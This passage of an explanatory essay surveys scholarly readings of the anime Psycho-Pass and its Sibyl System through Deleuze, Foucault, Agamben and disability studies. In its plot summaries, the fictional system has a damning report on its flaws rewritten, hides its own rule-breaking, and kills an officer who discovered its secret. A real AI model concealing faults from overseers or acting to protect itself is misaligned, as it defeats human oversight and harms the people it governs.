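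### Prediction instead of judgement

Siddiqui uses Deleuze's idea of the dividual in a legal argument. It starts with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described the law in 1897 as a prediction of what the courts would do. Siddiqui then turns to the legal scholar William MacNeil's work on Steven Spielberg's film of "The Minority Report". MacNeil argues that the authorities in such a world predict the facts themselves and bypass the courts, which makes legal rules unnecessary. Sibyl bypasses the courts completely. A citizen with a clouded Hue gets no hearing, so has no use for a lawyer's prediction of what a court would do.

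Siddiqui calls this an example of algorithmic governmentality. Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns defined the term as government that automatically collects and analyses large amounts of data to "model, anticipate and pre-emptively affect possible behaviours". Sibyl closely matches this definition. *A Postscript to the "Postscript on the Societies of Control"* (2024) argues that the "user", a human being reduced to predictable behaviour, has now replaced Deleuze's dividual. Either term would suit the people Sibyl scores.

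But Rouvroy and Berns also argue that this kind of government avoids dealing with people as reflective subjects. It works with scraps of data that mean little by themselves, and with profiles that no individual needs to know about. Sibyl, by contrast, needs citizens who know their Hues and take responsibility for them.

The later seasons and films, which Siddiqui also covers, complicate the idea of the dividual further. Kirito Kamui, the antagonist of the second season, survived a plane crash because surgeons rebuilt him from the body parts of many other people. The scanners cannot read him because the scan works only on a single person with a single mind. If Sibyl governed dividuals, it should have been able to read a man made of parts. Kamui argues that Sibyl can judge neither a group nor itself, and he eventually gets a Dominator pointed at Sibyl.

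In the third season, a secret organisation called Bifrost exploits the same weakness. Its leaders bet on social and political events and arrange the outcomes they want. They divide the work into small tasks and give them to vulnerable people, many of them immigrants, who barely know what they are contributing to. These people's Hues stay clear, and because Sibyl scans people one at a time, it doesn't detect a crime that emerges only from their combined tasks. In the 2023 film *Providence*, a new Conflict Coefficient scores whole communities.

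This material supports Siddiqui's view that Sibyl keeps extending its logic. It is weaker evidence of Urobuchi's original idea, because other writers led the second and third seasons.

### What officers can still choose

Siddiqui also finds some room for human choice, because an officer decides whether to pull the Dominator's trigger. Tsunemori calms frightened targets until their Crime Coefficients fall, so she can stun them instead of killing them. In the film *First Inspector* (2020), Sibyl bypasses its own rules and orders Inspector Arata Shindo to kill Bifrost's agent Koichi Azusawa. Shindo refuses, saying nobody may take away a person's right to atone, and Sibyl lets him make an arrest.

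Tsunemori's method works only because the system constantly updates the score. If the Dominator relied on a fixed record, talking to the target would not change its reading. Deleuze calls this kind of continuous adjustment modulation, and here an officer uses it to save the target's life.

The choice is limited, though, and Siddiqui is right to call it a "sliver of autonomy". An officer can be more merciful than Sibyl but not more severe. Tsunemori cannot use her Dominator on Makishima, even while he is killing her friend in front of her. The locked trigger stops her much as a barrier in Guattari's imagined city stops someone whose electronic card fails. Shindo's mercy, too, depends on Sibyl agreeing to it.

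### Where walls remain

Deleuze's account of control fits life below a Crime Coefficient of 100 very well. The Psycho-Pass follows people everywhere, changes with their moods and determines what is open to them. Kogami loses his rank as an Inspector when his coefficient rises, though he has committed no crime. Deleuze even anticipated something like the latent criminal. One of his examples of control was a new kind of medicine that picks out "potential sick people and subjects at risk", much as Sibyl picks out potential criminals.

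Deleuze explains much less about the cells for people whose reading goes over the limit. He expected confinement to give way to looser measures, and mentioned electronic collars that make offenders stay at home at certain hours. The Enforcers' situation is a little like this, since they may go out under an Inspector's supervision. Kunizuka's padded cell combines confinement with control, because its walls hold her in place while the gas responds to her latest reading.

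Careers in the series are also hard to fit to Deleuze's account, in which continuous assessment replaces the examination and companies keep their employees competing with one another. Sibyl still relies on its aptitude test. Hine adds that it has removed competition and guarantees everyone a job, a policy Hine compares to socialism. Siddiqui, by contrast, reads the series as a critique of neoliberal government, which turns political questions into economic ones. The scoring fits Siddiqui's description, but the job market fits Hine's better. Deleuze also wrote that people in a society of control are in debt rather than enclosed, but debt has no obvious role in Sibyl's power.

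Japan's closed border also fits Deleuze's account poorly. He expected frontiers to erode, but the Japan of the first season has shut itself off so completely that, according to Hine, genetically modified grain supplies 99 per cent of its food. The later instalments weaken this objection, since Sibyl expands abroad in the 2015 film and immigrants live in Japan by the third season. But enclosure persists after Sibyl is exported. In the 2015 film, the authorities in the country that adopts it keep latent criminals apart from everyone else. In a 2019 film, *Sinners of the System Case 1*, a supposedly humane facility uses drugs, therapy and work to make inmates harvest nuclear waste.

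Hine, Alam and Siddiqui differ over whether control has replaced discipline. Hine agrees with Deleuze that people now live in a society of control rather than a disciplinary one, but also compares Sibyl to the plague-stricken town in *Discipline and Punish*, where the authorities assigned everyone a place and separated the sick from the healthy. Alam says only that the panopticon doesn't explain certain aspects of algorithmic control, so discipline could survive alongside control. Siddiqui repeats the claim that population-wide control has replaced discipline, but also calls Sibyl an even more pervasive, algorithmic version of the panopticon.

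Deleuze's position was less absolute than Hine's. Celis describes Deleuze's hypothesis as a gradual replacement of disciplinary society, and the blog essay *Me, Myself and I* (2018) says it is hard to tell whether disciplinary society has ended. It clearly has not ended in *Psycho-Pass*, where Sibyl controls people in the open while their readings are low and confines them when their readings rise.

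The police kill people whose Crime Coefficient reaches 300, instead of adjusting or confining them. This power once belonged to kings. Deleuze allowed for this too, writing that methods from the societies of sovereignty might return "with the necessary modifications".

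## Why do scholars call Sibyl's rule biopolitical?

The officers who kill on Sibyl's orders work for the Ministry of Welfare. Sanchez (2018), in *Psychiatric Disability, the Human Monster, and the World of Psycho-Pass*, notices that their logo resembles the caduceus, a common symbol of medicine. The resemblance fits because Sibyl's Japan treats crime as an illness. A bad reading counts as a symptom, and the police are supposed to get the patient into treatment before he or she becomes violent.

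The helmet murder in episode 14 takes this idea to an extreme. The Argentine sociological article *De ficciones, tecnologías, controles y terrores* (Gendler, 2018) describes a police drone that approaches while the killer is beating a woman with a hammer. The drone ignores him, switches on its friendly hologram, tells her that her Crime Coefficient is rising and suggests therapy.

Scholars call Sibyl's rule biopolitical because the system manages the mental health of a whole population, much as a health authority might manage an epidemic. Unlike a typical health authority, Sibyl also kills people who fail its tests.

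### Safety as a form of control

Nakamura offers *Psycho-Pass* as a counterexample to the International Relations theorist Ken Booth, who called security and emancipation "two sides of the same coin" in a 1991 essay. Booth thought people were secure when they were free of obstacles, such as war, poverty, poor education or political oppression, that stopped them from doing what they would freely choose. Sibyl instead makes its citizens safe by taking over most of their choices. Nakamura contrasts Booth with Foucault, who thought that modern governments control people partly by keeping them safe.

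In Nakamura's account, surveillance becomes a biopolitical technology in several steps. Sibyl treats danger as a mental condition, so it has to observe everyone. The observations produce psychological knowledge, which supplies standards of health. Citizens adopt these standards because they want to be well, and they come to admire "mental beauty", the clear Hue that Tsunemori has without effort. Once people accept Sibyl's forecasts as certain, the police can present violence as prevention when they use it against anyone who falls short of the standards.

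Much of this control looks like kindness. Tsunemori's jellyfish assistant, Candy, seems to keep her company while supervising her body and mind. It counts her calories and recommends a supplement against mental contamination. Nakamura compares this with the sociologist Sharon Kinsella's work on cuteness in Japan, which describes how businesses such as gambling use cute designs to improve their image.

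Nakamura finds the same link between watching and care in the series' visual style. Many of the crimes happen where the scanners do not reach, including a ruined district, an offline drone factory and an abandoned boiler room at a school. The animators draw these places dark and rusty, while holograms brighten the supervised streets, so viewers learn to feel uneasy wherever nobody is watching. In episode 14, however, the murder takes place in front of the scanners.

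People also have to believe they are safe. In episode 13, Ginoza reports flaws in the system to Kasei, who replies that people's trust that Sibyl works perfectly matters more than whether it does. She warns that if officers doubt the Dominator, citizens may come to doubt the whole social order. Ginoza agrees to rewrite his report.

Nakamura concludes that emancipation tends inevitably to produce new forms of domination. Nakamura argues in an earlier chapter of the thesis that European critical theorists since Marx have often proposed forms of liberation that would themselves bring domination. Sibyl frees people from crime, unemployment and difficult decisions, and each freedom gives it another reason to watch them and decide for them.

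Booth wrote that emancipation, rather than "power or order", produces true security. He could reasonably reply that Sibyl provides order, and that a citizen who has to accept the job Sibyl chooses is not emancipated in his sense. The series shows how attractive safety without freedom can be, but one fictional society cannot show that emancipation always leads to domination.

Nakamura also calls governmentality a form of domination, although the chapter quotes an interview in which Foucault separates the two. He reserved "domination" for relationships that leave people very little room to act. In his terms, Sibyl governs a citizen who takes supplements to keep a clear Hue, but it dominates Kunizuka in her padded cell.

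### Who counts as abnormal?

Sanchez approaches the series through disability studies. Scholars in that field distinguish the medical model, in which disability is a defect in the person, from the social model, in which it results from how society treats people who differ from the norm. Sibyl follows the medical model. Ginoza and his colleague Masaoka each lose an arm and return to work with a cybernetic one, apparently without difficulty. Nobody can replace a troubled mind as easily as an arm, so Sibyl treats psychiatric disability as a contagion and isolates the people who have it.

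Sanchez argues that this system "criminalizes people instead of actions". Its treatment may also make latent criminals worse. The isolation facilities give them drugs and rest but keep them from one another and from artistic work, which the authorities consider risky. Kunizuka, a musician, never gets to play her guitar there.

Sanchez uses *Abnormal*, Foucault's lectures of 1974–75, to explain how illness became a police matter. Foucault described early psychiatry as a branch of public hygiene that had to define madness as both an illness and a danger. Psychiatrists gained authority over apparently motiveless crimes by claiming that they could recognise the hidden illness behind them, and perhaps even predict them. Sibyl is meant to do almost the same. Sanchez adds that research gives little support to the idea that mental illness itself makes people violent.

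The isolation facilities also have a background in Japanese history. Citing articles in the *Japan Times*, Sanchez writes that the Japanese government used subsidies to encourage hospitals to confine mental patients, and that Japan has about a fifth of the world's psychiatric beds. In 1964 a man with schizophrenia attacked the American ambassador, which strengthened the public's association of mental disorder with violence.

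Gendler is more interested in how Sibyl defines normality. Foucault wrote that modern governments use statistics to decide what is normal, and then try to bring people closer to it. Gendler argues that Sibyl's norm is low stress. The three bands of the Crime Coefficient sort people into those who are acceptable, those Sibyl can tolerate under certain conditions, and those it can eliminate. A victim of violence may end up in either of the last two groups, as though she were to blame for failing to stay calm.

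Gendler also explains how Sibyl benefits from latent criminals. In its early years, police work damaged many Inspectors' records, so Sibyl introduced Enforcers, latent criminals who protect the Inspectors' mental health by doing the most harmful part of the job, damaging their own. Gendler suggests that Sibyl needs latent criminals to exist, because fear of them, and of becoming one, justifies its rule. This claim is harder to establish, since a government can benefit from a fear without having created the danger for that purpose.

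The people at the top of this society are abnormal as well. Sanchez borrows two figures that Foucault connected with the French Revolution in *Abnormal*: the despot, or "monster from above," whom he associated with incest, and the rebel, or "monster from below," whom he associated with cannibalism. Sanchez casts Sibyl as the despot and Makishima as the rebel. The association with incest fits Sibyl loosely, because Sibyl keeps power among its own kind. But Sibyl also absorbs other people's brains, so the association with cannibalism fits it at least as well as it fits Makishima.

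The comparison does show that Sibyl treats abnormal people unequally. Hine points out that it negotiates with the criminally asymptomatic and offers them membership, even if they have murdered people. Latent criminals who have hurt nobody can at best become its hunting dogs. Sanchez wonders whether the scans miss asymptomatic people because Sibyl finds them useful, and whether Tsunemori's Hue stays clear because she is no threat to it. Sibyl's interests do not fully explain the readings, though, because the scans also flag people who are no threat to it, such as Kagari at the age of five and the hostage in the first episode.

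Sanchez also judges Tsunemori more harshly than Hine does. By keeping Sibyl running, she protects the comfortable life that people like her already have, and latent criminals suffer for it. Sanchez compares her to the citizens in Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" who know that their city's happiness depends on the suffering of one imprisoned child and stay anyway.

Resistance does not necessarily free people from Sibyl's norms either. Gendler sees Makishima as a product of the system he attacks, since Sibyl's inability to read him both excludes and protects him. His helmets set off riots in which frightened citizens begin to fight back. Some kill people without helmets because they believe those people have just taken theirs off. When they worry about how this will affect their records, one says he has read online that killing criminals lowers the Crime Coefficient.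 They have started to act for themselves, as Makishima wanted, but they still judge a killing by its effect on their score.

### The power to kill on the spot

In the Mediamatic essay, Alam objects that biopower alone cannot explain why Sibyl also kills people it classifies as threats, as kings once did. Hine raises the same objection, and both use Agamben's ideas to answer it.

Agamben thought biopolitics was older than the modern state. According to the Paris Institute's *What Is Bio-Medial-Politics?*, he believed the modern state merely exposed an old connection between power and "bare life." His model was *homo sacer*, a figure from Roman law whom people could kill but not sacrifice. Such a person is alive but has no political existence. A state of exception can put anyone in this position by removing the law's protection.

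Alam and Hine both see the Dominator as a machine for doing this. It acts as judge and executioner, leaving its target no chance to offer a defence. Hine adds that a lethal shot leaves unidentifiable remains, so there is no body to mourn and the authorities have no one to apologise to. The two accounts of Agamben are too similar to count as independent support for each other, and both use the same quotation from his book *State of Exception*.

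Hine goes further than Alam by distinguishing two kinds of emergency. In the first, a citizen breaks the law, refuses treatment or has a sudden rise in Crime Coefficient. In the second, somebody exposes a weakness in Sibyl and threatens its position.

The first kind is not much of an exception, because Sibyl's ordinary rule is to kill people whose reading reaches 300, and the Dominator applies that rule to everyone it can read. Foucault's account of racism fits well enough here, since he extended it to criminals and the mad. Sibyl divides people by their readings instead of their ancestry, but it likewise justifies killing some of them as a danger to the rest.

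Siddiqui defends a broader use of Agamben's term and argues that the emergency Sibyl was meant to end became permanent. In this reading, Sibyl can never announce that it has finished creating a peaceful society, because its extraordinary powers would then have no purpose. This explains how an emergency measure might become an ordinary rule, but it makes the term less precise, since everything Sibyl does would count as an exception.

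Kagari's killing in episode 16 is a much clearer case. His Crime Coefficient is below the lethal limit, so Kasei has to break Sibyl's rules to execute him for finding the brains. Because the shot destroys his body, many of his colleagues cannot tell whether he died or deserted.

Foucault's explanation does not cover this. Kagari had been useful to the police, and what he discovered endangered Sibyl more directly than it endangered the public. Agamben wrote that a state of exception serves "to make the norm applicable by temporarily suspending its efficacy". Kasei does something very similar when she breaks the rule that readings decide who may die, in order to keep the public believing in the readings.

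Governments usually announce an emergency, however, while Kasei hides what she has done. Sanchez describes Sibyl here as a despot that places itself above the law, and that may be enough to explain the scene. Tsunemori and Sibyl openly agree to an exception in the final episode, when she persuades it to let her override the Dominator's decision and spare Kogami. Alam sees this as a hopeful new use of Sibyl's power of exception. But Tsunemori still needs Sibyl's permission, and the exception does not help other latent criminals.

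*Biopoder* (Teotonio, 2025), a Brazilian undergraduate law thesis, suggests another theory of the killing, based on Achille Mbembe's idea of necropolitics. Mbembe, a Cameroonian philosopher, argued that modern states still decide who may live and who must die. Teotonio argues that the Dominator makes killing a technical act instead of a human one. But a person still has to decide whether to pull the trigger, which is a problem for this reading.

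Hourigan (2018), in *The symptoms of the just*, argues that the first two seasons erase the courts and move legal power into a kind of surveillance that "compels compliance through coercion". Without an established body of law, it is hard to say who is responsible for violence that the authorities call just. Hourigan also describes Sibyl's rules as cut off from social recognition, which makes that recognition a constant threat to Sibyl's legitimacy. Kagari's death fits this account, since Sibyl has no court that could try him for what he knows and could not let one hear him.

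### The hostage in the first episode

The hostage has committed no crime, yet Sibyl classifies her as a patient, then a target, then a patient again. The police take an interest in her as a matter of health management. Hine describes her condition as a "psycho hazard", a severe shock that contaminates her. Sibyl treats distress as contagious, and Sanchez notes that the system measures the stress level of whole areas. On this view, her innocence is as irrelevant as it would be if she had an infectious disease.

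Health management also explains why she receives treatment afterwards, but it does not explain why the Dominator unlocks to kill her. Her recovery shows that she was treatable, so killing her would have been a mistake even in medical terms. The gun applies the same limit to everyone, and she has no chance to say that she is the victim. For those few seconds she resembles Agamben's *homo sacer*, although Sibyl has not suspended any of its rules. Unlike *homo sacer*, she regains her place in society when her reading falls.

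The hostage survives because Tsunemori does not accept the reading. Tsunemori stops Kogami as he is about to carry out Sibyl's order, though Hine describes this as cancelling the order. Her Dominator works on him only because he is a latent criminal, so she saves the hostage from Sibyl's classification by using the same classification against him. If another Inspector with a clear record had been about to fire, her trigger would have stayed locked.

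Her mercy also helps Sibyl, because the woman's recovery makes the official story easier to believe. According to Alam, that story treats such cases as technical glitches and human officers as a safety net. If Kogami had fired, he could have said that he was following the Dominator, and no court would have decided whether that was a good enough answer.
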